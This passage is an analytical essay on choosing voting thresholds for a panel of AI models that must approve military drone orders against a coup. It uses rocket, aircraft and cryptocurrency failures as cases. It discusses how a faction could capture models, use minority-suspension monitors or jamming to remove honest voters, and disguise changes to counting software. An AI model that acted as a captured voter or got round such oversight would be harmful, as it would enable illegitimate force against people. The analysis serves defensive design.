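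A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the crews' votes only carry the order out. The five centers therefore protect the country against a rogue crew but not against a rogue president. The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program screens out people who might launch without an order, and also people "who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered". But an authorization gate needs voters who would refuse an order, at least when it is unlawful.

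A gate meant to stop a coup should not have a backup like the aircraft. The aircraft makes sense for deterrence, because an enemy who knows that the missiles can launch without the centers has less reason to attack the centers. But if a backup can release the drones without the models' votes, the faction would capture the backup and ignore the models. If a gate needs a backup, opening the backup should take at least as many captures as opening the gate.

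A Minuteman complex is also mostly cut off from outside computers, and it is so old that most modern ones couldn't connect to it anyway. One officer told Wiese that people who work with the codes call this "protection through antiquity". It would be hard to give a gate the same protection, because AI models need modern hardware, regular replacement and current information, and each of these gives an attacker an opening.

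### Four computers and a cracked diode

DeVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle as their main precedent for voting among AI modules. It flew with four matched computers running the same program. A fifth ran backup software written by a different company, in case an error in the shared program stopped all four at once.

On May 13, 2008, technicians were loading fuel for the space shuttle mission STS-124 when one of the four computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the launch team stopped the countdown. While engineers looked for the problem, the last two computers also began to disagree, so that no two of the four agreed. NASA's *Test Stories* reports that none of the computers was faulty. A diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, weakening some of the electrical pulses. The least sensitive receiver missed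 those pulses first. As the crack widened, the others began to miss them too, each at a different point.

The broken unit behaved like the treacherous commander who sends each lieutenant a different order, except that the fault was accidental. Four computers should be enough to survive one such fault under the 3f + 1 rule, and NASA agrees that the Shuttle had enough, but the software meant to detect and isolate faults couldn't handle this kind. Four participants in the generals' problem can cope with one traitor only if they tell each other what they have received, and having four computers doesn't ensure that they do this.

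An earlier fault had split the same computers two against two. A technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable, so signals bounced back along it. The reflections distorted the signal only where two of the computers happened to be. NASA calls it lucky that this happened in a laboratory.

A gate could have the same trouble if its models receive slightly different versions of the file on an order. Each model could sign a fingerprint of the file along with its vote, and the gate could count together only votes with the same fingerprint. A model that received a damaged copy would then drop out of the count, so the designer would have to allow for some honest votes being unusable.

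In April 1981, NASA postponed the Shuttle's first flight by two days because the computer running the independently written backup software could not synchronize with the other four. Using different software protects against a shared mistake, but it also gives the parts of a system more ways to disagree when nothing is seriously wrong.

### When safety checks remove the wrong participant

Many fault-tolerant systems try to detect a faulty participant and exclude it, much as a gate might suspend a model that keeps disagreeing with the others. NASA describes a test of this on TTP/C, a communication network designed for cars and later used in some aircraft. Researchers bombarded one of its controller chips with heavy ions to cause random errors. The damaged chip sometimes sent its messages slightly early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages but chips with slow clocks rejected them,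 and the network's membership rule then stopped the two groups from communicating.

As a remedy, the network required any chip in the smaller group to shut itself down. This worked when the error passed quickly. But if the damaged chip was in the larger group, the healthy chips in the smaller group shut down, while the damaged one kept running and could divide the remaining chips again. In several of many thousands of runs, the whole system eventually failed. Later versions of the chip have better protection against such errors.

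If a gate suspended whichever models were in the minority, a faction could use that rule to remove honest models. Two captured models could vote with the majority on every doubtful order, and the gate would suspend the models that had read the file more carefully.

Safety checks can also shut down every redundant computer. As a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed in Taipei on June 14, 2020, its three primary flight control computers shut down almost simultaneously. The pilots lost the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the spoilers that press the aircraft onto the runway. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and none of the 87 people on board was hurt.

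According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary of the investigators' findings, each computer calculated the rudder command in two channels and shut down if the results differed by more than a limit. At touchdown, the first computer's channels were out of sync while the pilot was working the pedals, so their results differed by more than the limit and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then the third, which shut down for the same reason.

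Three computers protected the Airbus against the failure of any one, but a single over-sensitive check disabled them all. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) treats this as an instance of the generals' problem, though it is at least as good an example of failures with a shared cause. If every model on a gate had the same monitoring program, and that program withdrew any model that behaved unusually, the gate might lose all its voters during a coup, when the orders would be unlike any the program had processed before.

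For a long time, engineers took Byzantine faults less seriously than theorists did, partly because the theoretical solutions need so many processors. RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, reports that a series of Byzantine incidents almost grounded a major type of fly-by-wire airliner.

### Five keys and one break-in

Unlike aircraft systems, which break down by accident, threshold systems that guard cryptocurrency face attackers, who often have the resources of a state. The public can usually see the result of an attack on a blockchain.

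The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. In 2022 Ronin had nine *validators*, computers whose signatures approved transfers, and moving money out through its bridge to the Ethereum blockchain required five signatures. On March 23, attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the digital dollar USDC in two transactions, worth more than $500 million in all. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

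Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so a break-in at the company should have left the attackers one signature short of the five they needed. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains how they got the fifth. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge in users, and Axie DAO, the organization behind another validator, let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers phished one employee, got into the company's systems, took control of its four validators and used the old permission to get Axie DAO's signature.

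| Ronin's rule | Signatures needed to force a withdrawal through | Validators needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9, before the theft | 5 | 5 |
| 8 of 9, after the theft | 8 | 2 |

If Ronin had required six signatures, the same break-in would not have been enough to steal the money. Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), because some validators lagged behind the blockchain and couldn't always sign. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which meant that any two lagging validators could stop every withdrawal.

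Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to increase it from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. This was a good plan if other organizations were to run the new validators. If the company had added 12 of its own to the four it already ran, one break-in would have given an attacker 16 of the 21 keys. The permission had also put one of the five outside validators in the company's capture group. A list of who owns each model on a gate would miss this kind of link. The designer would also need to know who can act for each owner, including through arrangements that everyone believes have ended.

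Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal of 5,000 ether had failed. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large outflows. So a high threshold does not by itself ensure that anyone notices when attackers defeat it, even when the attack leaves a public record. Investigators could later use that record to match the signatures on the false withdrawals to the five validators they suspected.

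A much larger rule failed in November 2026. Chainflip, a service for exchanging currencies between blockchains, divides its signing key among 150 validators, of which 100 must take part to sign anything. Under the 3f + 1 rule, the system should withstand 49 captured validators. Chainflip also replaces the key every three days, as recommended in the theory of mobile attackers. An attacker still took about $12 million in a transaction signed with the key, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip says it has found how the key was exposed and has prevented a repeat, but it has not published the explanation.

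It seems unlikely that anybody broke into 100 validators for $12 million. More probably, a single flaw exposed the key or enough of its pieces at once, so the attacker had to succeed only once. If so, that is a reason to give each model on a gate its own key and count separate signatures, rather than have the models combine pieces of one key. Otherwise, the software that handles the pieces would put every model in the same capture group.

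The restaking service KelpDAO had no threshold on the route that attackers used in April 2026. A single verifier approved messages between blockchains, and an attacker who compromised it took $292 million in one transaction. Runtime Verification notes that the program holding the money worked as designed.

### Signers who approved the wrong thing

The largest theft from a multi-signature wallet took place on February 21, 2025, when Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost more than $1.4 billion. The wallet held a reserve of ether, and transfers from it needed the approval of at least three signers. The attackers didn't need to steal any signer's key, because the signers themselves approved the transfer, believing it was routine.

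The attackers changed what Bybit's signers saw on their screens. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers targeted Safe{Wallet}, the outside service through which the signers reviewed and approved transactions. DL News reported that the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s systems and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said afterward that every signer had seen the same disguised transaction.

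None of the signers had been captured, but every approval was a mistake. Adding signers who used the same screen would have added more mistaken approvals. A signer who checked the transaction another way, such as with separate software that read the raw instructions, might have helped.

Those instructions, which the signers approved, changed the program that controlled the wallet rather than sending a payment to the thieves. The new program contained functions that let the attackers empty the wallet without further approval. A faction could likewise disguise a change to a gate's counting software or list of models as maintenance, so the people who approve such changes should not all rely on the same screen to check them.

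Drift, a decentralized cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, in an attack that Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes to North Korean actors. BlockSec found that the attacker spent weeks preparing and used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five signers on Drift's Security Council to sign harmful transactions in advance. The attacker held the signed transactions until a convenient moment, then used them to take over the exchange's administration. The attacker could then easily add a worthless asset as collateral, inflate its price, loosen the withdrawal limits and borrow everything valuable.

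Two approvals out of five is a low threshold, and a higher one would have forced the attacker to deceive more people. But the delay between signing and use mattered as much. Drift's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), refers to "durable nonces", a Solana blockchain feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it. If the signatures had expired within minutes, the attacker could not have collected two of them weeks apart and used them together. If a gate's approvals never expired, a faction could gather them for a routine order in the spring and use them during a crisis in the autumn, when the same order would mean something else.

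The largest theft involved no threshold that anyone has described. On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) reports that analysts attributed this theft, too, to a North Korean hacking unit. Exchanges keep some of their money in wallets that pay customers without a person approving each payment. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, without anyone stealing its keys.

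Binance says the intrusion took months. The attackers used a tampered developer download and a fake recruitment process, and the company's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Of the thefts, this one most resembles an automated army with no check on its orders, because anyone who could submit an instruction to the signing system could have it carried out far faster than people could intervene.

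### One fault in most of Ethereum's software

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, applies a quorum rule to a very large group of validators. Each validator deposits ether, and its vote counts in proportion to its deposit. A block becomes *final*, meaning the network treats it as irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it in the required rounds. Two conflicting histories could both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits had broken the voting rules, because any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the deposits must overlap by at least a third (2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓). Validators who cast contradictory votes lose part of their deposits.

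Anyone can run a validator, but most people use one of a few programs. If many validators run the same program, an error in it affects them all at once, and the same fractions determine how bad the result can be.

| Share of the votes affected by one faulty program | What the fault can do |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The other validators can still make blocks final |
| Between one-third and two-thirds | Nothing new becomes final |
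| More than two-thirds | An invalid block can become final |

Ethereum's developers therefore urge people not to choose the most popular program. In May 2023, some of the programs on the main network became overloaded, and the network stopped finalizing blocks twice in two days, for about 25 minutes and then for a little over an hour. It kept producing blocks, partly because some people were running other programs that could handle the load.

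Diversity helped less on Holesky, a test network where developers tried out an upgrade called Pectra on February 24, 2025. Three separately written programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address in their Holesky settings for the contract that receives deposits. They accepted an invalid block that two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected. The three faulty programs had most of the votes, so most of the network followed the invalid chain, and blocks did not become final again for about two weeks.

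Holesky failed because three teams had made the same mistake in a setting, outside the parts of the software where their designs differed. Nobody had attacked it, and the failure did not depend on one program being dominant. A gate whose models came from seven developers could fail the same way if every developer loaded the same outdated list of lawful commanders.

Holesky recovered slowly because validators that had voted for the invalid chain couldn't switch freely. A vote for the correct chain might contradict an earlier vote and cost them part of their deposit. The rule against voting twice prevents a split, but here it also held honest validators to their mistake. The same problem applies to a gate. If honest models have signed a wrongful order to hold position, they can't sign a rightful order to defend the parliament under the same decision. Somebody needs a way to open a new decision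 quickly, and a faction that controls it could use it to get conflicting orders approved.

If Ethereum's blocks stop becoming final for long, the network recovers by gradually reducing the deposits of validators that aren't voting, until those still voting have two-thirds of what remains. This suits a payment network, where the process can take weeks and people can repair their machines in the meantime. On a gate, the same rule would help a faction that could jam the honest models' signals, because the gate would gradually reduce the honest models' voting weight until the captured ones had a quorum.

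### Why a gate is not a wallet

| System | Rule | What happened | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman squadron | 2 of 5 crews | No publicly known unauthorized launch | – |
| Space Shuttle, 2008 | 4 computers compared results | All four disagreed on the ground | One cracked diode |
| Airbus A330, 2020 | 3 computers, each taking over from the last | All three shut down | One over-sensitive check, present in each |
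| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 keys | Theft | One break-in and one forgotten permission |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 signers | Theft | Altered software at one supplier |
| Holesky, 2025 | Two-thirds of the votes | Two weeks without finality | One wrong setting, in three programs |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 signers were enough | Theft | One campaign that deceived two people |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 validators | Theft | Unpublished |

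In every failure whose cause is public, a single fault or attack campaign was mainly responsible. This is strong evidence that designers should look for shared causes before adding voters. It doesn't show that thresholds rarely work, because the thefts they prevent seldom make the news, and nobody knows how many there have been.

The thefts are a poor guide to how well the models would judge, because a key signs whatever its holder or thief submits. Someone who steals five keys can therefore give five approvals to any transaction. A model that reads the order is a further obstacle, unless the faction has stolen the model's signing key. At Bybit, such a model might have noticed that the supposedly routine transfer would replace the wallet's program. But a model might also misread the law and refuse a proper transaction, a risk that keys alone don't carry.

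Thieves also want approval and gain nothing from paralysis, so a wallet's owner can respond to any suspicion by stopping everything. Ronin's bridge stayed closed for three months after the theft, which was probably the right decision, though unpleasant for users. Loyal forces, however, may lose the country if they can't move for three hours. The thefts are therefore good evidence of how attackers get actions approved, but almost no evidence of how they would block them. The best evidence on blocking comes from accidents like the A330's and Holesky's, and a faction deliberately looking for such a weakness could presumably cause at least as much disruption as those accidents did.

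The thieves were also outsiders. They had to phish employees and tamper with downloads because they had no authority over the people who held the keys. A faction of generals or ministers might give instructions to the staff who run the models and describe the work as routine.

And money can often be replaced. By Donnelly's count, others froze about $2.84 billion in assets that Binance's attackers left behind, and the exchange said that by October 31 it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets. Sky Mavis and its investors repaid Ronin's users. A wallet's owner can accept a small chance of a bad approval and insure against it, but insurance can't make up for a government's drones firing on its parliament.

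## How should the threshold be chosen?

A higher k makes it harder to force a wrongful order through but easier to block a rightful one. To choose k, a designer has to weigh how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do.

### Weighing the two losses

For one kind of order, the expected loss from requiring k approvals is

L(k) = P<sub>w</sub>H<sub>w</sub>F(k) + P<sub>r</sub>H<sub>r</sub>B(k)

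The first half covers wrongful force. P<sub>w</sub> is the probability that a faction will submit a wrongful order of this kind while the gate is in service, F(k) is the probability that the order then passes, and H<sub>w</sub> is the harm if it does. The second half covers rightful force. P<sub>r</sub> is the probability that the government will need to give a rightful order of this kind, B(k) is the probability that the gate blocks it, and H<sub>r</sub> is the harm if it does.

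Only F and B depend on k. The other four terms affect the choice only through the ratio

R = P<sub>w</sub>H<sub>w</sub> / P<sub>r</sub>H<sub>r</sub>

If R is 100, a 1% chance of forcing an order through counts as much as the certainty of blocking one.

Suppose a faction has a 10% chance of capturing each of seven models, independently, and honest models never make mistakes. The chance of exactly j captures is C(7, j) × 0.1<sup>j</sup> × 0.9<sup>7−j</sup>, where C(7, j) is the number of ways to pick j models from seven. F(k) is the sum of these chances from j = k upward, because forcing an order through takes k captures. B(k) is the sum from j = 8 − k upward. The last two columns of the table add a 1% chance that a single cause captures all seven models.

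| Approvals required (k) | Chance of forcing through | Chance of blocking | Forcing through, with shared cause | Blocking, with shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 1.02% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% | 1.0006% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 1.00001% | 53% |

Without the shared cause, requiring five approvals instead of four makes forcing through about 15 times less likely and blocking about nine times more likely. Whether five is the better threshold depends on R.

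Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, solved this problem for committees that accept or reject business projects. Their members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. Let q be the chance that a member approves a good project divided by the chance that the member approves a bad one, and let r be the same ratio for rejections. The best k satisfies

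r<sup>n−k</sup>q<sup>k</sup> ≥ R ≥ r<sup>n−k+1</sup>q<sup>k−1</sup>

The left side is the probability that a good project gets exactly k approvals, divided by the probability that a bad one does. The right side is the same ratio for k − 1 approvals. A committee should therefore accept a project only if the number of approvals it gets is strong enough evidence to outweigh R.

In the seven-model example, q is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and r is 1/9. Exactly four approvals are 9 times as likely for a rightful order as for a wrongful one, exactly five are 729 times as likely, and exactly six are 59,049 times as likely. The best threshold changes at these values of R.

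| Chance of capturing each model | Four approvals are best if R is | Five are best if R is | Six are best if R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 to 19 | 19 to 6,859 | 6,859 to about 2.5 million |
| 10% | 1/9 to 9 | 9 to 729 | 729 to 59,049 |
| 20% | 1/4 to 4 | 4 to 64 | 64 to 1,024 |

Nobody can estimate R precisely, but the ranges are wide enough that a rough guess may do. R varies widely between orders. A faction may win the country if the gate blocks an order to retake the parliament from it, or if the faction forces through an order to seize the parliament. The harms are similar, so R for deployments around the parliament depends mostly on which situation is more likely. It might well be close to 1, in which case four approvals would be best. But wrongly approving an order to fire on a crowd could kill hundreds of people, while a government that has to wait can usually find another way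 to deal with the crowd. If R is 100 for such orders, they should need five approvals.

A faction would describe its order as the kind that needs fewer approvals. The gate should therefore ignore the order's stated purpose and set the threshold by what the order would let the drones do, such as release weapons or enter a district.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. With R at 100 and a 10% chance of capture, the best rules are 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 5 of 7, 9 of 15 and 17 of 31. In each case an order passes if approvals outnumber refusals by at least three. The best fraction falls toward one half as the group grows, so two-thirds has no special status in this calculation. But the calculation assumes that the additional models are independent.

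### When one cause captures every model

With the 1% shared cause, the chance of forcing an order through never falls below 1%. Raising k from five to seven lowers that chance from 1.02% to 1.00001% but makes blocking an order 15 times as likely.

The shared cause doesn't change which k is best, because it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever k is. Suppose R is 100 and a rightful order that is certain to fail counts as a loss of 1. For thresholds of four, five, six and seven, the expected loss is 0.28, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.52 without the shared cause, and 1.28, 1.05, 1.16 and 1.53 with it. Five approvals are best in both cases, so changing k can't lower the expected loss any further, but halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it by about 0.5.

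*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, compares an industrial safety system in which either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown with one in which two of three must agree. The *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits each system's chance of failing when needed into a part due to independent failures and a part due to shared causes. The independent part is three times as large for the two-of-three system, but the shared part is the same for both, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor.

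An international safety standard, IEC 61508, has a checklist for estimating what share of a sensor's failures have a shared cause. The estimates range from 1% to 10%, and the share in the seven-model example is about 9%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores seem arbitrary. The standard also deals with accidents, whereas a faction will look for shared causes deliberately, so the designer of a gate should probably assume a larger share.

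A higher threshold helps much more when a shared cause captures only some of the models. Suppose the shared cause still has a 1% chance of occurring but captures only four of the seven models, and the faction still has a 10% chance of capturing each of the other three. With four approvals required, the chance of forcing an order through is again about 1.3%. With five it falls to about 0.3%, and with six to about 0.03%. A designer therefore needs to know the size of the largest capture group before choosing k.

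Complete agreement can even be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) considered witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They assumed even prior odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was so biased that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness mainly adds evidence that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court called the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

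A similar calculation for the seven-model gate gives a strange result if we assume that rightful and wrongful orders are equally common, and that captured models approve wrongful orders and refuse rightful ones.

| Models that approve | Chance that the order is wrongful |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 | 0.0017% |
| 7 | 2.1% |

Approval by all seven models is weaker evidence than approval by six, because a single refusal rules out a cause that captures every model. However, rejecting unanimous approvals at the gate would help little, because a faction that controlled all seven models would tell one of them to refuse.

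### Choosing a rule before knowing who will govern

The analysis so far assumes that a single designer sets R. In a real country, the government may worry most about orders being blocked, while the opposition worries most about wrongful orders being carried out.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which voting rule people would choose if they didn't know which side of future decisions they would be on. Each person expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* come from decisions that others make against that person's interests. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and disappear under unanimity. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number of people who have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

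Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity, because every voter becomes indispensable and can hold out for a better deal. AI models don't bargain like this, but their suppliers might. If every order needed approval from all seven models, each company could demand better terms by threatening to withdraw. With a threshold of four, the military could do without any one of them. For a gate, the larger decision costs are probably delay and blocked orders. *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, a paper about committees that consider one proposal after another, describes a similar tradeoff in which unanimity causes too much delay and weak majorities adopt poor proposals.

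In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision mattered. They distinguish dictatorship from a rule that lets any member act for the whole group, which they consider more dangerous for most people. The same distinction applies to a gate. If one chosen model makes every decision, the faction has a 10% chance of capturing it, but if any one of seven models can authorize force, the faction has a 52% chance of capturing at least one.

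Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to use one rule for every decision. They think people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights, and would accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. They also see nothing special about a bare majority, writing that 51% of voters "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent."

Their argument works only if people are uncertain about their future position, and they concede that it has little relevance where one lasting coalition already has a clear advantage when the rules are written. A country would therefore do best to set the threshold long before a crisis, when neither the government nor the opposition knows which of them will need protection from the other. A ruling party that expects to stay in power has less reason to worry about wrongful orders and will tend to choose a k that is too low.

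### Should every model have an equal vote?

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members are equally reliable. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule in a more general setting, and *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) restates it for members with different abilities. Each member gets a weight based on how informative their opinion is, and the committee approves if the total weight of those in favor reaches a threshold. Like R here, the threshold depends on how common each situation is and how much harm each error does.

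If a faction has probability c of capturing a model, and the model is otherwise always right, its weight is 2 ln((1 − c)/c). A model with a 1% chance of capture has a weight of 9.2, one with a 10% chance has 4.4, and one with a 30% chance has 1.7. The first should therefore have about twice the vote of the second and more than five times that of the third.

This result assumes that the chance of capture is fixed, but a faction would target the models with the largest votes, as it would if votes were weighted by reputation, so equal votes seem wiser. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the best threshold with equal votes is the same whether members vote for what they believe or adjust their votes to make a good outcome more likely. This helps a designer who can't predict which the models will do, although the proof assumes that all members are trying to reach the right decision, and captured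 models aren't.

With equal votes, adding poorly protected models can be worse than leaving them out. Suppose a faction has a 1% chance of capturing model A and a 30% chance of capturing each of B and C, and that these chances are independent. If A decides alone, the faction succeeds 1% of the time. If two of the three must approve, it succeeds 9.4% of the time, usually by capturing B and C. It can also block orders more than nine times as often as when A decides alone. The designer should leave B and C out of the vote until their suppliers protect them better.

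### Starting force and halting it

Stopping an attack seems safer than starting one, so a designer might let a few models halt an attack that many had to approve. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, note that a voting rule can require different majorities for different options. Sah and Stiglitz call an organization a *polyarchy* if it acts as soon as any one member approves. If any single model can halt the drones, the models form a polyarchy for halting.

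Suppose drones need approval from five of seven models to start an action, and stop if h models call for a halt. A faction that faces loyal drones can stop them by capturing h models.

| Models needed to halt (h) | Captured to halt loyal drones | Chance, at 10% per model | Can honest models halt an attack that five captured models approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52% | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | yes |
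| 3 | 3 | 2.6% | no |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | no |

The faction must capture three models to block a new order on this gate. But if two models can halt the drones, the faction needs only two, because it can let the loyal drones take off to defend the parliament and then halt them.

But if halting takes three models, the halt fails in the worst case, when the faction has captured five models and approved an attack, because only two honest ones remain. The same conflict arises for every n and k. Once a faction has captured k models, the n − k honest ones can halt the attack only if h is at most n − k. But h must be at least n − k + 1 to make halting as hard for the faction as blocking, so no value of h meets both conditions.

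A designer can choose different thresholds for different actions. For a strike on people who aren't shooting, a low h is best, because a needless halt does little harm and failing to halt may kill many people. For drones defending a building against armed attackers, h should be at least the number of models an attacker must capture to block an order. Minuteman squadrons favor continuing even more strongly, since several launch centers together can override one that tries to inhibit a launch.

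A halt could also be temporary. Two models might be able to make the drones hold fire for ten minutes without leaving their positions, but not repeat the pause during the same operation. If the faction had forced the attack through, ten minutes might give the victims time to escape and officials time to cut the drones' power or communications. If the faction had used the pause against loyal drones, those drones could resume afterward. A faction that had planned its assault for those ten minutes would still benefit, so the pause should last only as long as people need to respond to it.

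Setting h at three and requiring five models to keep approving the action both let three dissenters stop it, but jamming affects the two rules differently. If drones stop only when three models call for a halt, jammed models can't stop them. If drones continue only while five models keep approving, jamming three models stops them. The first rule suits defenders who expect jamming, and the second suits weapons that should never operate out of contact.

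### Majority, two-thirds or unanimity

**A bare majority**, four of seven, is best when wrongly using force and wrongly withholding it would be about equally bad. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* credits the political scientist Douglas Rae with showing in 1969 that simple majority is the best rule in symmetric cases like this.

A theorem by Kenneth May gives another argument for simple majority. As Goodin and List explain, simple majority is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters equally and both options equally, never turns against an option because it gained support, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Higher thresholds favor the default outcome. Goodin and List argue that this bias needs its own justification, such as the presumption of innocence in criminal trials. Requiring five approvals creates a presumption against force, which is sensible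 for an airstrike but hard to justify when only loyal drones protect the parliament from a faction.

A bare majority is vulnerable to splitting. If each drone counts votes for itself, one captured model may be enough to cause a split, so this threshold needs a trusted counter.

The case for **two-thirds**, or five of seven, is strongest when there is no such counter. The expected loss then includes a third term for splits, which require at least 2k − 7 captured models. The chance that the faction has enough models for a split is 52% with a threshold of four, 2.6% with five, 0.018% with six and 0.00001% with seven. These are upper limits on the chance of a split, because the faction also needs honest models to sign both orders. Requiring five approvals avoids both the 52% risk of a split with four and the 15% risk of blocking with six. Even without the term for splits, five is the best choice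 for any R between 9 and 729, so a designer who is very unsure about R is unlikely to regret it much.

A designer who dislikes the bias toward inaction could require five votes to forbid an action as well as five to permit it. Goodin and List call this a symmetrical special majority. Its drawback is that a four-to-three vote decides nothing. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and always reach a decision when one side has more votes. Indecision is a more serious problem for a drone in the air than for an office, because the drone has to do something before the question can be taken up again.

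**Unanimity** is best when a wrongful approval would be catastrophic and a refusal would do almost no harm. In the example, R has to exceed 59,049. An order to use a weapon that could kill most of a city's population might qualify.

The best argument for unanimity is that it makes a committee harder to capture. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models an outsider who bribes committee members to approve a project. All the members can see whether the project is good, so one honest member would be enough if nobody offered bribes. Adding members helps only by making bribery more expensive, and unanimity does this best because the outsider has to pay everyone. If a committee of seven that needs five approvals can deter bribery, a committee of five that needs all five can too, and it costs less.

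Name-Correa and Yildirim also recount a 2007 result by the economist Dal Bó. If votes are public and the rule is anything less than unanimity, an outsider can capture a committee for almost nothing by offering bribes that depend on how everyone votes. The outsider can promise each member a large reward if that member's vote is decisive. Everyone then approves, so no vote is decisive and the outsider never pays the large reward. A faction could put similar pressure on suppliers by telling each company that the other six have already agreed, so resisting would bring punishment without stopping the order. Under unanimity, a company would know that its refusal could stop the coup.

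Threats make the problem worse than bribes alone would, and the outsider prefers them because a successful bribe has to be paid, while a successful threat never has to be carried out. In the simplest version of the model, where all members are equally corruptible, the committee must grow in proportion to the value of the prize. Control of a country is so valuable that a military could hardly find enough AI models to deter a faction by numbers alone.

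But the outsider in this model only wants approval, so nobody pays a member to refuse. If approval must be unanimous, one captured AI model could ground every drone. That is a decisive objection to requiring unanimity for anything the government might urgently need to do.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017) prove in *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees* that varying the number of voters, as would happen if some models were sometimes offline, improves a unanimous committee's average accuracy and harms a majority committee's. They suggest that unanimity might be preferable to majority voting in such cases, but the improvement is too small to matter here. If each voter is right 90% of the time, each of the two answers is correct half the time, and the committee has three members half the time and seven the other half, unanimity gives the right answer about 80% of the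 time and majority voting about 98%.

### From capture groups to k

A designer should choose k last, because the earlier steps may change the number of models or show that no threshold works. Suppose a military has nine models from nine suppliers and a single trusted counter.

The first step is to list the capture groups. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the *coupling factor*, the common property that exposes several components to it. Looking for coupling factors is easier than imagining every possible attack. Their list includes shared software, staff, procedures, interface and location. They also recommend a general allowance for unidentified shared causes. On a gate, this would be something like the 1% in the example. In this case, listing the groups shows that three of the nine models run in one company's data center.

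The designer then sets the tolerances. The gate should withstand the capture of any one group or any two separate models, one mistaken approval, and one honest vote that is late or otherwise unusable. Because of the shared data center, the gate has to withstand three captured models.

The next step is to check whether any threshold k works, using the conditions for mistaken and unusable votes. A wrongful order could receive four approvals, three from captured models and one by mistake, so k must be at least five. A rightful order might receive only five approvals, so k can be at most five. A threshold of five would therefore work, but no threshold would work if the military later replaced the counter with drones that count approvals for themselves.

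The military therefore moves two of the three models to other hosts. The gate now has to withstand only two captured models, and any k from four to six works. With a 10% chance of capture per model, there is still about a 5% chance that the faction captures more than two of the nine. A designer who finds that too high should go back to the second step and protect the models better or add more. He and Yu likewise treat choosing the models and the threshold as one problem, in which the designer also weighs cost, speed, capability and the countries whose laws apply to the models.

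The designer compares losses only after that. The best threshold is five of nine for deployments around the parliament, where R is close to 1, and six of nine for orders to fire on people, where R is around 100.
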